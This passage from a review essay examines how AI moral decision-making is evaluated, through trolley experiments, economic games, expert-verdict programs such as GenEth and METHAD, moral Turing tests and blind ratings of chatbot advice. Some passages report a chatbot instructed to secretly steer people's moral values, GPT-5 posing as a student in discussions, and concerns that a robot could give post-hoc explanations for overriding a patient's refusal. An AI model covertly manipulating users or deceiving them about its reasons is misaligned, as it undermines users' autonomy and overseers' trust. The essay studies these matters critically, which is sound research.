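In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the study was too small for this comparison and call it "perhaps a missed opportunity". But they maintain that the real-choice group alone had at least a 97% chance of revealing a link as strong as the one for hypothetical choices. That is hard to reconcile with the standard error above, which implies a chance of just over 50%, unless they scaled the ratings differently for this calculation.

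Plunkett and Greene (2019) also dispute the finding that students' hypothetical judgements were unrelated to their real choice. According to the reply, they subtracted each student's approval of doing nothing from the same student's approval of the sacrifice, and found that the difference was marginally related to the real choice. But they agree that studying hypothetical judgements can't replace studying real decisions.

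Another weakness is that students may not have believed the set-up. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shocks would follow, they gave an average of 55%. Only 12 had been completely certain, most reported feeling very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results. But the average student thought the shocks were more likely fake than real, and so wasn't facing quite the decision the experiment was meant to create.

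The difference between 16% and 34% is less disputed, but its meaning isn't settled. Many psychologists would say that real stakes made the students reason more about consequences. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that nobody observed the reasoning, only whether students pressed a button. They suggest that people may weigh the options the same way in both versions but have a different bias towards acting. In a logistic model like those fitted to the Moral Machine data, the log-odds of pressing are about 0.7 on paper and 1.7 in the laboratory. A modeller could reproduce the difference by adding 1 to a constant term, without changing the weight given to each mouse.

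Two percentages aren't enough to tell whether the bias or the weights changed, but an experiment that varied the number of mice could show which did. If only the bias changes, moving from a hypothetical choice to a real one should shift the log-odds by the same amount whether the larger group has two mice or ten. If each mouse counts for more when it is real, the shift should grow with the number of mice.

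### Real shocks to real people

The same group later ran the experiment with humans. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two studies in which 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third person. The recipients were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that to redirect a shock, participants had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button attached to that person's shoulder.

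This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict behaviour, "moderately" according to the abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his own account. Taken with the mouse study, this suggests that a person's stated judgements only weakly predict what that person will do.

Participants then saw the shocks delivered and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly, and Bostyn writes that the first decision revealed nothing about the second. It may seem odd that two-thirds of people repeated a choice that didn't predict their next one. But if 79% choose the same option in each round, independently of what they did before, the expected share who switch is

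2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33.

So a model could predict both decisions correctly for most participants just by naming the popular option, without knowing anything about individuals.

The switching also counts against any model based only on the number of people who will be hurt. That number was the same both times, but by the second choice some of the people on the chairs had already been hurt. Among other considerations, one participant thought the pair were better off because they had each other, and another didn't want to be responsible for what fate had decided. A model of these choices needs at least a record of who has been hurt, and a questionnaire that presents every dilemma as a fresh case would never show this.

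Stated judgements are still useful. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that people seldom make such decisions themselves but constantly judge others who do. If a hospital wants to know how the public would react to a robot's decision, a survey of judgements is the right test. It is a poor test only for a model meant to predict what those people would do in the robot's place.

### Choices in a virtual car

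Researchers can't set up real collisions, so some have tried virtual reality instead. Bostyn and colleagues cite several studies, including *Virtual Morality* (2016) by Francis and colleagues, for the finding that people are more likely to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than in written dilemmas. This matches the direction of the mouse result, although nobody is at risk in virtual reality.

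In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) used virtual reality to test decision models. Participants steered a virtual car towards two obstacles, drawn at random from objects, animals and people, and had to choose which to hit. The researchers fitted a range of models to these choices and found that simple models, which place every obstacle on a single scale of value, described the choices well.

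A single scale is a more demanding hypothesis than it sounds. It can be written as the logistic formula used for the Moral Machine data, with an added parameter τ for the noise in the decision:

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B) / τ))

where v is an obstacle's value. Suppose that τ is 1 and that people spare a child over an adult 73% of the time, and an adult over a dog 73% of the time. Each figure implies a difference of 1 in value, so the child must be worth 2 more than the dog, and people should spare the child over the dog 88% of the time. A model with a separate probability for every pair makes no such prediction. With ten kinds of obstacle, it would need 45 probabilities, whereas the scale needs only nine differences in value.

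Sütfeld and colleagues also put participants under severe time pressure, which made their choices less consistent. In the formula, this could appear as a higher τ. Raising τ from 1 to 2 would reduce the 88% to 73% even if nobody's values had changed. A model fitted to unhurried choices would then rank the obstacles correctly but overestimate how reliably drivers in an emergency act on that ranking.

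The researchers see the inconsistency as a reason to let algorithms decide in traffic. It is a fair reason not to copy panicked drivers, but an algorithm can also make the wrong decision consistently.

Virtual reality adds the speed, movement and view through the windscreen that a written dilemma lacks, but there is still no victim, prosecution or injury to the driver. The most realistic imaginary version in FeldmanHall and colleagues' study gives some reason to hope that context can make up for missing stakes, but this was one small study about money and shocks, and nobody can run the equivalent check for fatal collisions. Drivers are also told that they will certainly hit one of two clearly visible obstacles, whereas in actual traffic they would usually brake and hope to miss both.

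### What economic games add

Economic games can have real stakes, because players in most laboratory versions keep the money they earn. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. In decades of experiments, proposers have typically offered around 40% of the sum, and responders have often turned down low offers, even though refusing costs them money.

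A purely selfish responder would accept anything above zero. A selfish proposer who expected this would offer the smallest possible amount, so this pair of agents is wrong about both roles. But a selfish proposer who knows that people refuse low offers looks much more human. Suppose the sum is £10, and responders accept an offer of £2 half of the time, £4 95% of the time and £5 always. The proposer's expected earnings are then

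- offering £2: 8 × 0.5 = £4.00
- offering £4: 6 × 0.95 = £5.70
- offering £5: 5 × 1 = £5.00

and the best offer is £4. An agent that cares about nothing except its own money thus matches the human average. This is equifinality again, and more data on average offers won't remove it. Data from responders can, since the selfish agent would accept offers that people refuse. So can the dictator game, where the other player has no power to refuse and a selfish agent gives nothing.

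### Matching several patterns at once

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) compared simulated populations with human ultimatum game data in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*. They tested agents that acted on values, on norms, on both or on self-interest, and checked how often each population's behaviour fell inside the 95% confidence interval for human players. Populations of agents with both values and norms fell inside it most often. The researchers attribute the stable part of an agent's behaviour to values and the changing part to norms.

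To see why the combination might help, consider what each mechanism implies in its simplest form when the agents play repeatedly:

| Agent | Average offer | Refuses low offers? | Changes with experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, expects others to be selfish | As low as possible | No | No |
| Selfish, knows that people refuse low offers | Substantial | No | Only if responders change |
| Gives fairness a fixed weight | Substantial | Yes | No |
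| Follows a norm learned from other players | Whatever is usual | If that is usual | Yes |
| Fixed values and learned norms | Substantial | Yes | Yes |

Three of these agents make substantial offers whatever the others do, so the average offer can't separate them. Refusals rule out the merely prudent agent, and behaviour over several rounds then distinguishes fixed values from a mixture of values and norms. An agent that relies on norms alone needs other players to have a usual practice it can follow. If all of its partners start with tiny offers, it will treat tiny offers as normal.

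Matching several patterns by luck is also harder than matching one. Suppose a wrong model has a 30% chance of landing inside the human interval on any one measure. If the measures were independent, its chance of matching all four would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The true chance is higher because the measures are correlated: high offers and few refusals tend to go together. A wrong model can also pass because it has enough adjustable parameters to fit many different patterns. Larooij and Törnberg illustrate this problem with von Neumann's joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant. If the modeller tuned four weights to get four matches, she has calibrated the model but still needs to test it against a pattern she didn't use, such as behaviour in a different game.

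The confidence interval is an awkward pass mark because its width depends on the sample size. If human offers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the interval around the average is about ±8 points with 25 players and ±2 with 400. A model that misses the average by 5 points therefore passes with 25 players and fails with 400, although its error is the same. As with the blame formula earlier, it is better to decide in advance how large an error the purpose allows, and then collect enough data to detect an error of that size.

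### Language models as players

Mei and colleagues (2024) made the broadest early comparison of this kind in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They had versions of ChatGPT play games including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, and compared the choices with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. GPT-4's choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of a randomly chosen person. Where its choices differed from the human average, they tended to be more generous and cooperative.

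The meaning of "indistinguishable" depends on the test, which compares a random choice by the chatbot with a random choice by a person to see which is more typical of people. If 60% of people gave away half of their money and 40% gave nothing, a chatbot that always gave half would tie with the person 60% of the time and be judged more typical the other 40%, so it would never lose. The test can show that the chatbot's individual choices are ordinary, but it doesn't detect that a population of these chatbots would have no selfish players, while 40% of the people in this example give nothing.

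In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4 play each other. Language models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but badly in games where two players with different preferences have to coordinate. GPT-4 coordinated better with human partners when it had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This doesn't necessarily make it a better model of a person, because people don't always stop to predict.

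All these models are old by now, so the results may not hold for current ones, but the design still has a problem. A language model can't keep the money it wins, so it has nothing at stake. It is like FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants who read a description, and its training text is full of people saying what they would do. The people it is compared with may have nothing at stake either, since much of Mei and colleagues' human data came from classroom games, which students generally play without being paid. If a model is more generous than people who play for money, it may have learned from what people say they would do, although companies also train their models to be helpful, which could have the same effect. To separate these explanations, researchers could have one group play for real money and another for imaginary money, and see which group the model resembles more.

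### Equal averages, different people

Suppose that people in a dictator game have £10 each, and half of them give £5 while the other half give nothing. Here they are beside two invented models:

| | Gifts | Mean | Standard deviation | Share who give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Half give £0, half give £5 | £2.50 | £2.50 | 50% |
| Model A | Everyone gives £2.50 | £2.50 | £0 | 0% |
| Model B | 80% give £1.25, 20% give £7.50 | £2.50 | £2.50 | 0% |

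Model A matches the average exactly, but nobody gives the amount it predicts. Comparing standard deviations shows that Model A is wrong, but Model B matches both the average and the standard deviation and still predicts every person's choice incorrectly. The real data on pain and money contain a milder version of this problem. The standard deviations were similar, at £4.80 for real choices and £5.43 for imagined ones, but the imagined figure seems to come from two people who kept everything and 24 who kept nothing.

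Researchers therefore need to compare entire distributions. One way is to rank the gifts in each group from smallest to largest and average the gaps between gifts of the same rank, which gives the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance. This distance is £2.50 for Model A and £2.25 for Model B, so matching the human standard deviation hardly brings Model B closer to the human data. The distance would be zero only if the model gave £0 and £5 equally often.

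The average is enough for a charity forecasting its total income from a large crowd, so the charity could use any row of the table. But a robot deciding whether to rely on one stranger's help would need more than the average, because half of the strangers will give it nothing.

A model can match the distribution of human choices perfectly and still differ from people in how consistently each individual behaves. Human choices vary mostly because people differ, with some reliably generous and others reliably selfish. When a researcher runs one language model 200 times, its choices vary because it generates text partly at random. The model could give £5 in half of its runs and £0 in the rest without representing either type of person. To test whether it represents them, the researcher would have to give each simulated individual several games and check whether those who share in the first also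 share in the others as often as people do.

Taillandier and colleagues warn that simulated players who start with different biographies won't necessarily keep behaving differently, since a model's training may pull them all towards the same socially acceptable answers.

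## Expert verdicts and blind ratings

Matching people's behaviour can't show that a machine decides well. An agent that behaved exactly like the participants in FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment would let a stranger take painful shocks rather than give up about £12, and nobody wants that from a care robot. Some researchers instead ask experts for the right answers and count how often the machine gives them. Others show people a machine's answer next to a human's, without saying which is which, and ask which is better.

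### Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns from ethicists how to compare two actions. In one example, a car can take control from its driver. An ethicist scores each action on features such as preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A positive score means that the action satisfies the corresponding duty, and a negative score means that it violates that duty.

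In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The verdict is to leave the driver alone, so the program stores the difference, (0, 0, 2), meaning this action scores two points higher for autonomy and is otherwise equal. It also stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as an example of a wrong preference.

The program starts with a rule that accepts every preference, and raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule rejects the wrong ones. After the first case, the rule is

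Δautonomy ≥ −1

In the second case, the driver is weaving between lanes with nothing in the way. This time the verdict is that the car should take control, which gives (0, 2, −2). The old rule rejects this preference because −2 is below −1, so the program tightens the rule and adds an alternative:

(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

This rule accepts both correct preferences and rejects both reversed ones. The method, inductive logic programming, is attractive mainly because people can read the resulting rule and trace each part of it to the cases behind it.

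They can also look for mistakes. The published rule, derived from six driving cases, has five alternative conditions. Under one, an action is preferable if it scores at least one point higher on staying in lane. Under another, it is preferable if it scores at least one point higher on preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the car can either stay in its lane and hit a cyclist, or leave the lane and miss her. The rule then makes staying preferable to leaving, and leaving preferable to staying. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything an assisted driving system might do, and expect more cases to refine the rule. But a test that mostly reuses the original cases is unlikely to reveal this kind of contradiction.

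### Who marks the exam?

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules in four domains: reminding patients about medication, asking them to reconsider a treatment decision, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered 28 questions each, and their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases (88%).

However, the program had learned from about 60% of the cases in the questions. Answers on those cases can show whether other ethicists share the verdicts in the training data, but only the remaining 11 or so questions test whether the rules work on new cases. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%). These totals don't separate new cases from old ones, so the four outsiders' agreement on new cases could be anywhere from 61%, if all 17 disagreements were about new cases,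 to 100%, if none were.

Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, but on six questions that majority depended on the vote of the project's own ethicist. The 17 disagreements were spread over 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so five questions had one dissenter and six had two. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the outside ethicists must have split two against two on those six.

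When authors or their collaborators act as the experts, their later agreement with the program can be partly agreement with themselves, because they may have helped choose the cases, score their features and decide the verdicts. Anderson and Anderson find it reassuring that their ethicist also agreed with the program on new cases. This suggests that the rules extend the ethicist's views consistently, but it can't show that those views are right or that others share them. A stronger test would have outside ethicists write new cases and record their answers before anyone runs the program.

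The ethicists and the program also worked from different information. The ethicists read descriptions such as "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit", while the program received numbers. In the case of a driver speeding to a hospital, the input already gives taking control a score of −1 for preventing harm. A car on the road would have to work out that score. Anderson and Anderson think that rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more clearly would raise the agreement. It probably would, but it would make the questions easier without improving the program.

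### Correcting for lucky agreement

Two judges can agree often just because they both usually give the same answer. Suppose a system and an expert each judge 200 cases:

| | Expert: permissible | Expert: impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| System: permissible | 145 | 15 |
| System: impermissible | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 170 cases, or 85%. But each calls 80% of the cases permissible, so even if their answers were unrelated, both would say "permissible" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "impermissible" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the system covers:

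κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
 = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A system that called everything permissible would agree with this expert 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa depends on the mixture of cases, so kappas from studies with different mixtures are hard to compare. If both judges had called half of the cases permissible, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa also gives equal weight to wrongly permitting an action and wrongly forbidding one. In the table, the system permits 15 of the 40 actions that the expert forbids. That could be disastrous on a ward, while forbidding 15 harmless actions might only be annoying. A paper should include the whole table as well as the kappa.

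Researchers also need to report how often the experts agree with each other. If two ethicists agree on 98% of cases, a system that agrees with them on 85% is clearly worse than a second ethicist. If they agree on only 80%, it may be as good as one. In GenEth's test, the outsiders were unanimous on 17 questions, split three to one on five and split evenly on six. The noise ceiling for these four people is therefore

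17 × 4 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 95

out of 112 answers, which is exactly what GenEth achieved. This is better than 85% sounds, although four ethicists are too few for a reliable ceiling, and a program with a high score on questions that split the experts evenly has not settled who was right.

### METHAD and the choice of easy cases

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to medical ethics. The researchers' program, METHAD, gives advice based on the principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which many medical schools teach. The researchers translated three of these principles into inputs a computer can process: beneficence (helping the patient), non-maleficence (not harming the patient) and respect for the patient's autonomy.

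METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a network of factors such as the patient's wishes and the expected benefit of a treatment. Each factor i has a value Aᵢ, and a weight wⱼᵢ says how strongly factor j raises or lowers it. A common version recalculates all the values repeatedly until they settle:

Aᵢ ← f(Aᵢ + Σ wⱼᵢ Aⱼ)

where f squeezes the result into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Machine learning adjusts the weights so that the network gives the desired answers for the training cases. According to the review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, METHAD's output runs from 0 (against an intervention) to 1 (in favour).

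With such a scale, the researcher has to choose whether to measure error as the average distance from the expert's verdict or as the share of cases on the wrong side of 0.5. Suppose a cautious system always gives 0.6 when the expert says 1 and 0.4 when the expert says 0. Its average error is 0.4, but it never recommends the wrong option. A bolder system gives exactly the expert's number in nine cases out of ten and the opposite in the tenth. Its average error is 0.1, but it gives one patient in ten the wrong advice with complete confidence. Judging clinical advisers by average distance alone could therefore favour the more dangerous system.

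The choice of cases matters at least as much. *METHAD*, from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, describes a project that uses realistic hospital situations where people generally agree on which resolutions are permissible. The plan was then to give the program new but similar cases and compare its answers with expert judgements. This is a sensible start, since a program that fails on easy cases isn't ready for hard ones. But hospital staff presumably ask an ethicist for help mostly when the answer isn't obvious, so a high score on settled cases would be weak evidence that the program can give the advice they need.

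The paper drew several published commentaries. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, compare METHAD with the agent-deed-consequence model, which evaluates a person's intentions, the action itself and its results. Testing which approach gives better advice would require cases where the two models disagree, and experts who favour neither. Another commentary, *Ethical Algorithmic Advice*, gives reasons for caution about such systems in general.

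The bioethicist Craig Klugman raises a different worry in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*. He imagines an ethicist who wants to save a hospital money by refusing treatment to diabetics with heart or kidney disease. A human could see that this puts money before something more important, he says, while an AI can't check itself and refine its choices in this way. The objection doesn't quite fit METHAD, whose three principles are about the individual patient, not the hospital's budget, but a test on familiar cases could miss this kind of failure. Meier told the same publication that the team wanted to know whether algorithms could solve bioethical problems at all, and whether that would be desirable, and wasn't trying to build a product to replace human decisions.

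### Grading the reasoning

A system can get a one-word verdict right by luck. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) therefore asked experts to write marking schemes for the reasoning. For each scenario, an expert lists at least 20 non-overlapping criteria for a good answer and weights each by importance. The criteria belong to five dimensions, including whether the answer identifies the relevant considerations and whether it sets out its reasoning clearly. A second expert can then add to the list or edit it. The collection has 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In a separate part, the experts had to reason strictly within one given moral framework.

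For the patient who refuses a dose, one criterion, with a weight of 3, might be that the answer addresses whether she understands the consequences. Another, with a weight of 1, might be that it mentions her anxious daughter. If these were the only two criteria, an answer that met only the first would score 3 of 4 points, whatever it recommended. This makes the method useful for cases where reasonable people reach different conclusions, and developers can see what an answer left out.

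A marking scheme still depends on the experts who write it. Because the second expert edits the first one's list, the finished scheme can't show how much two independently written lists would have overlapped. Chiu and colleagues see the two perspectives per case as a way to capture a range of views on good reasoning, which is reasonable but doesn't measure how much the experts agree. To measure that, they could have two experts independently write schemes for the same 50 cases, then mark the same answers with both schemes and compare the scores.

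*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked language models to write the marking schemes themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and several smaller models received the original instructions for 100 of the cases. MoReBench's own judge then assessed whether a model's criteria expressed the same moral point as each human criterion. The best models captured 89% of the human considerations.

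This is a good sign that these models can list what experts care about when asked. But the percentage counts only the criteria the models missed, so a model that added 40 irrelevant ones would score the same. Listing considerations is also easier than using them. A model might mention that the patient understands her choice, yet give the same recommendation it would have given if she were confused. A researcher can detect this failure only by changing that fact and asking again.

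### The moral Turing test

Another approach is to have ordinary readers compare a machine's answers with a person's, since experts are expensive and most people who ask a chatbot for advice aren't experts.

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a computer passes a test of intelligence if human judges can't distinguish its answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied this idea to ethics in 2000. In their moral Turing test, the judges read moral discourse by a human and by a machine, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. However, a machine could fail this test by being better than the human. If one of two advisers is always patient and fair, a judge may correctly guess that it is the machine. Allen and colleagues therefore also proposed a comparative version, where the judges say which answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at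 least as well as the human.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz reject the whole approach in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016). They argue that a test based on imitation is open to deception. It can also reward poor reasoning and morally inferior behaviour, because a machine may have to act worse than it could to seem human. The judges see only the output, so if a care robot gives a convincing explanation for overriding a refusal, they can't tell whether the robot used that reason or produced it afterwards. Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification, which for them means designing systems whose reasoning is transparent and accountable, so that people know in advance how the systems will act.

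The comparative test avoids part of this objection because it doesn't reward a machine for copying human faults, but it doesn't make the machine's process any more visible. A defender could reply that we can't look inside people either, and still judge their moral character from what they say and do. But we usually know people for longer than it takes to read ten short paragraphs, and we see whether they act on what they say. Verification is also limited, because nobody can yet read a large language model's reasoning from its code. Philosophers still argue about the test, most recently in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025), a reply to criticism by Diane Proudfoot.

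### Students against GPT-4

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions with the same people. They asked 68 philosophy students to explain why each of ten actions was or wasn't wrong. Five of the actions were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two raters picked the best student answer for each action. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model now several generations old, answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

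The final sample of 286 American adults first compared the answers in each pair without knowing that a computer had written any of them. Only seven later guessed that an AI was involved. Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, virtuous and trustworthy, and agreed with them more, but saw no difference in compassion. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. For nine of the ten pairs, between 59% and 82% chose correctly, which was significantly better than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary moral Turing test but passed the comparative one.

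The preference was consistent but fairly small. Over the ten pairs, participants on average chose GPT-4's answer as the more intelligent about three more times than the student's, which would be 6.5 choices to 3.5 if nobody had answered "no preference". For virtue, the gap was only 1.2 choices. Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall effect as large, but their measure reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, which can be high even when the preference is small.

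It is less clear what participants were responding to. In the published example, about the robbery, the student and GPT-4 both answered that the act was wrong, so a preference for one answer is a preference for its explanation. GPT-4's answers were also about 25% longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. When asked how the answers differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the study, attributes the result to style.

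Participants also explained in their own words why they thought an answer came from a computer, and two trained raters sorted these comments into themes. The raters agreed well enough on only one theme, rational versus emotional, so the researchers rightly dropped the others. The weighted kappa for that theme, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65.

To separate style from content, an editor could rewrite the students' reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in a student's style, and people could rate all four versions blind. If they preferred GPT-4's style whether the reasons came from the students or GPT-4, the original result would mainly reflect a preference for that style.

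### The newspaper's ethicist

Students in an introductory course are not a very demanding comparison. In *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?*, published in 2025 after circulating as a preprint, Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray compared a GPT model with a sample of ordinary people and then with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder, people rated the model's moral explanations slightly above those of the ordinary participants. In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated the advice of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The raters in both studies didn't know who had written what.

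In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised readers to treat such results with caution. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) note in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of the columns appeared before GPT-4o's training cutoff. The model may therefore have seen Appiah's answers.

Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that the two sets of answers would be closer in style. Their raters included 17 experts (academics and clergy) as well as business students and members of the public. Blind ratings of usefulness on a seven-point scale did not differ significantly between Appiah's answers and GPT-4's. When other participants had to choose between the two answers, they chose GPT-4's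 57% of the time.

The experts chose GPT-4 over Appiah 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in that comparison. The confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so this result can't show that experts think the model is as good as Appiah, let alone better.

The main study had 642 participants from the general public, in three groups:

| What participants saw | Choices in favour of AI (%) |
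|---|---|
| Only the dilemma, with a choice between a human expert and an AI | 27.4 |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8 |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7 |

The last two groups read identical texts, so the 7-point difference between them must come from the labels (or chance, which is unlikely with p = 0.005). The larger jump from 27% to 47% is harder to interpret because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which answer was more useful. Meincke and colleagues accept that this change in the question may explain part of the jump.

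On four dilemmas, people liked GPT-4 less after seeing its advice than before. These were relatively unemotional questions, such as whether it is acceptable to move unattended beach gear. Appiah told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

### When readers think they know the author

Readers can still guess whether a human or an AI wrote a text when its source is hidden. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people read justifications for choices in moral and non-moral scenarios, and earned a small bonus for each author they correctly identified as human or AI. They were right 64% of the time with one version of GPT-3.5 and 71% with a slightly newer one.

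Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But the participants formed these beliefs themselves, so they may also have attributed answers to an AI because they disliked them. The labels in Meincke and colleagues' experiment are better evidence because the researchers decided who saw them.

In the most emotional dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, participants agreed more with the models than with people. This result was significant only for the newer model, which was also less willing than people to accept the sacrifice. Since the measure of agreement combines the verdict with its justification, the model may have scored well only because it gave the more popular verdict.

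Both papers came out in 2026 but tested models that were already old. Meincke and colleagues ran their pilot in 2023, and the GPT-3.5 models are older still. Both papers support the earlier finding that people often rate a language model's moral answers highly when they don't know the source, but neither replicates it with current models. Newer models probably write at least as well, but readers may also have become better at recognising their style, so we can't assume the same percentages would hold for them.

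### What the winning answer has won

A preference in blind ratings is decent evidence that a particular group of readers finds some answers more useful or convincing than others. That matters to anyone who builds an adviser, since people ignore advice they find useless. Blinding also rules out the explanation that readers were impressed by the word "expert" or put off by the word "AI".

Passing the comparative moral Turing test is weak evidence that an agent's answers are right. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 19 of 20 questions slightly better than a nurse, and in the twentieth tells a patient to stop taking a drug she needs. Even if every rater notices the mistake, the chatbot wins 95% of the comparisons and easily passes. No hospital should use the chatbot, but it passes because the test counts how often its answers win and ignores how bad the losing answers are. Researchers could catch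 such mistakes by also asking experts to mark any answer they consider unacceptable, and by publishing the worst answers alongside the average ratings.

If the raters don't notice the mistake, the chatbot wins all 20. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people who find a model virtuous and trustworthy will accept bad advice from it without much thought. In that case, a high rating from people who can't recognise the errors may measure how much harm the errors could do.

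## Evidence from real interactions with deployed systems

The harm from bad advice depends on how people act on it, and raters in a blind comparison don't have to act on the advice they rate. Records of people using an agent can show how they respond to it and whether simulations or benchmarks correctly predicted its behavior. A survey can measure what the public thinks a care robot should do when a patient refuses a dose, but it can't show what the robot does the two-hundredth time this happens, or whether patients have started hiding their pills.

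### Discussion groups with a hidden machine

Experiments give the clearest evidence of how people respond, because the researcher decides who talks to the agent. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026), 217 university students discussed a self-driving car dilemma for ten minutes in online groups of three. The car could swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course to protect the passenger, or choose at random. In 31 groups, all three members were students, while in the other 62, the third member was GPT-5 posing as a student. In 29 of those 62 groups, GPT-5 had a supportive persona that sought consensus, and in 33 it had a contrarian persona that questioned people's assumptions. Each student chose an option and justified it alone before and after the discussion.

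The program replied at irregular intervals to seem human, and fewer than 30% of the students who had talked to it recognised it as an AI. Two coders checked whether each claim in the discussion came with a reason or a qualification. In the supportive groups, an average of 86% of a student's claims did, compared with 77% in the contrarian groups and 76% in the human-only groups. The evidence for a difference between the supportive and human-only groups is thin, because the p-value of 0.028 would rise to about 0.056 after a standard correction for comparing two personas with the human-only groups.

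Of the 205 students with complete answers, 42 changed their choice after the discussion. The estimated chance of changing was 30% with the contrarian AI, 21% with the supportive one and 17% without an AI, and none of these differences was significant. Jin and colleagues conclude that the AI affected how students argued more than what they decided. But the confidence interval for the odds of changing with the contrarian AI runs from about two-thirds to seven times the odds without an AI, so the study was too small to rule out a large effect on decisions. The analysis also recorded only whether students changed their choice, so it can't show whether they moved towards what the AI had argued for.

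Other experiments measure people's values directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire each time. Before writing about the second dilemma, some chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI-generated answer. Since everyone received AI advice, any difference between the groups must come from the conversation. The paper reports that people's priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns.

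*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, but its chatbot was instructed to secretly guide people's ratings up or down. The experiment therefore tests deliberate influence, and ordinary chatbots may not have the same effect.

### What Claude's conversations contain

Conversation logs cover far more people than the few hundred in experiments like these, and those people bring their own problems rather than a topic the researcher picked. The best-known study of values in such logs is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from eight days in February 2025. A language model removed the conversations that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210 (44%) where Claude had to use some judgement.

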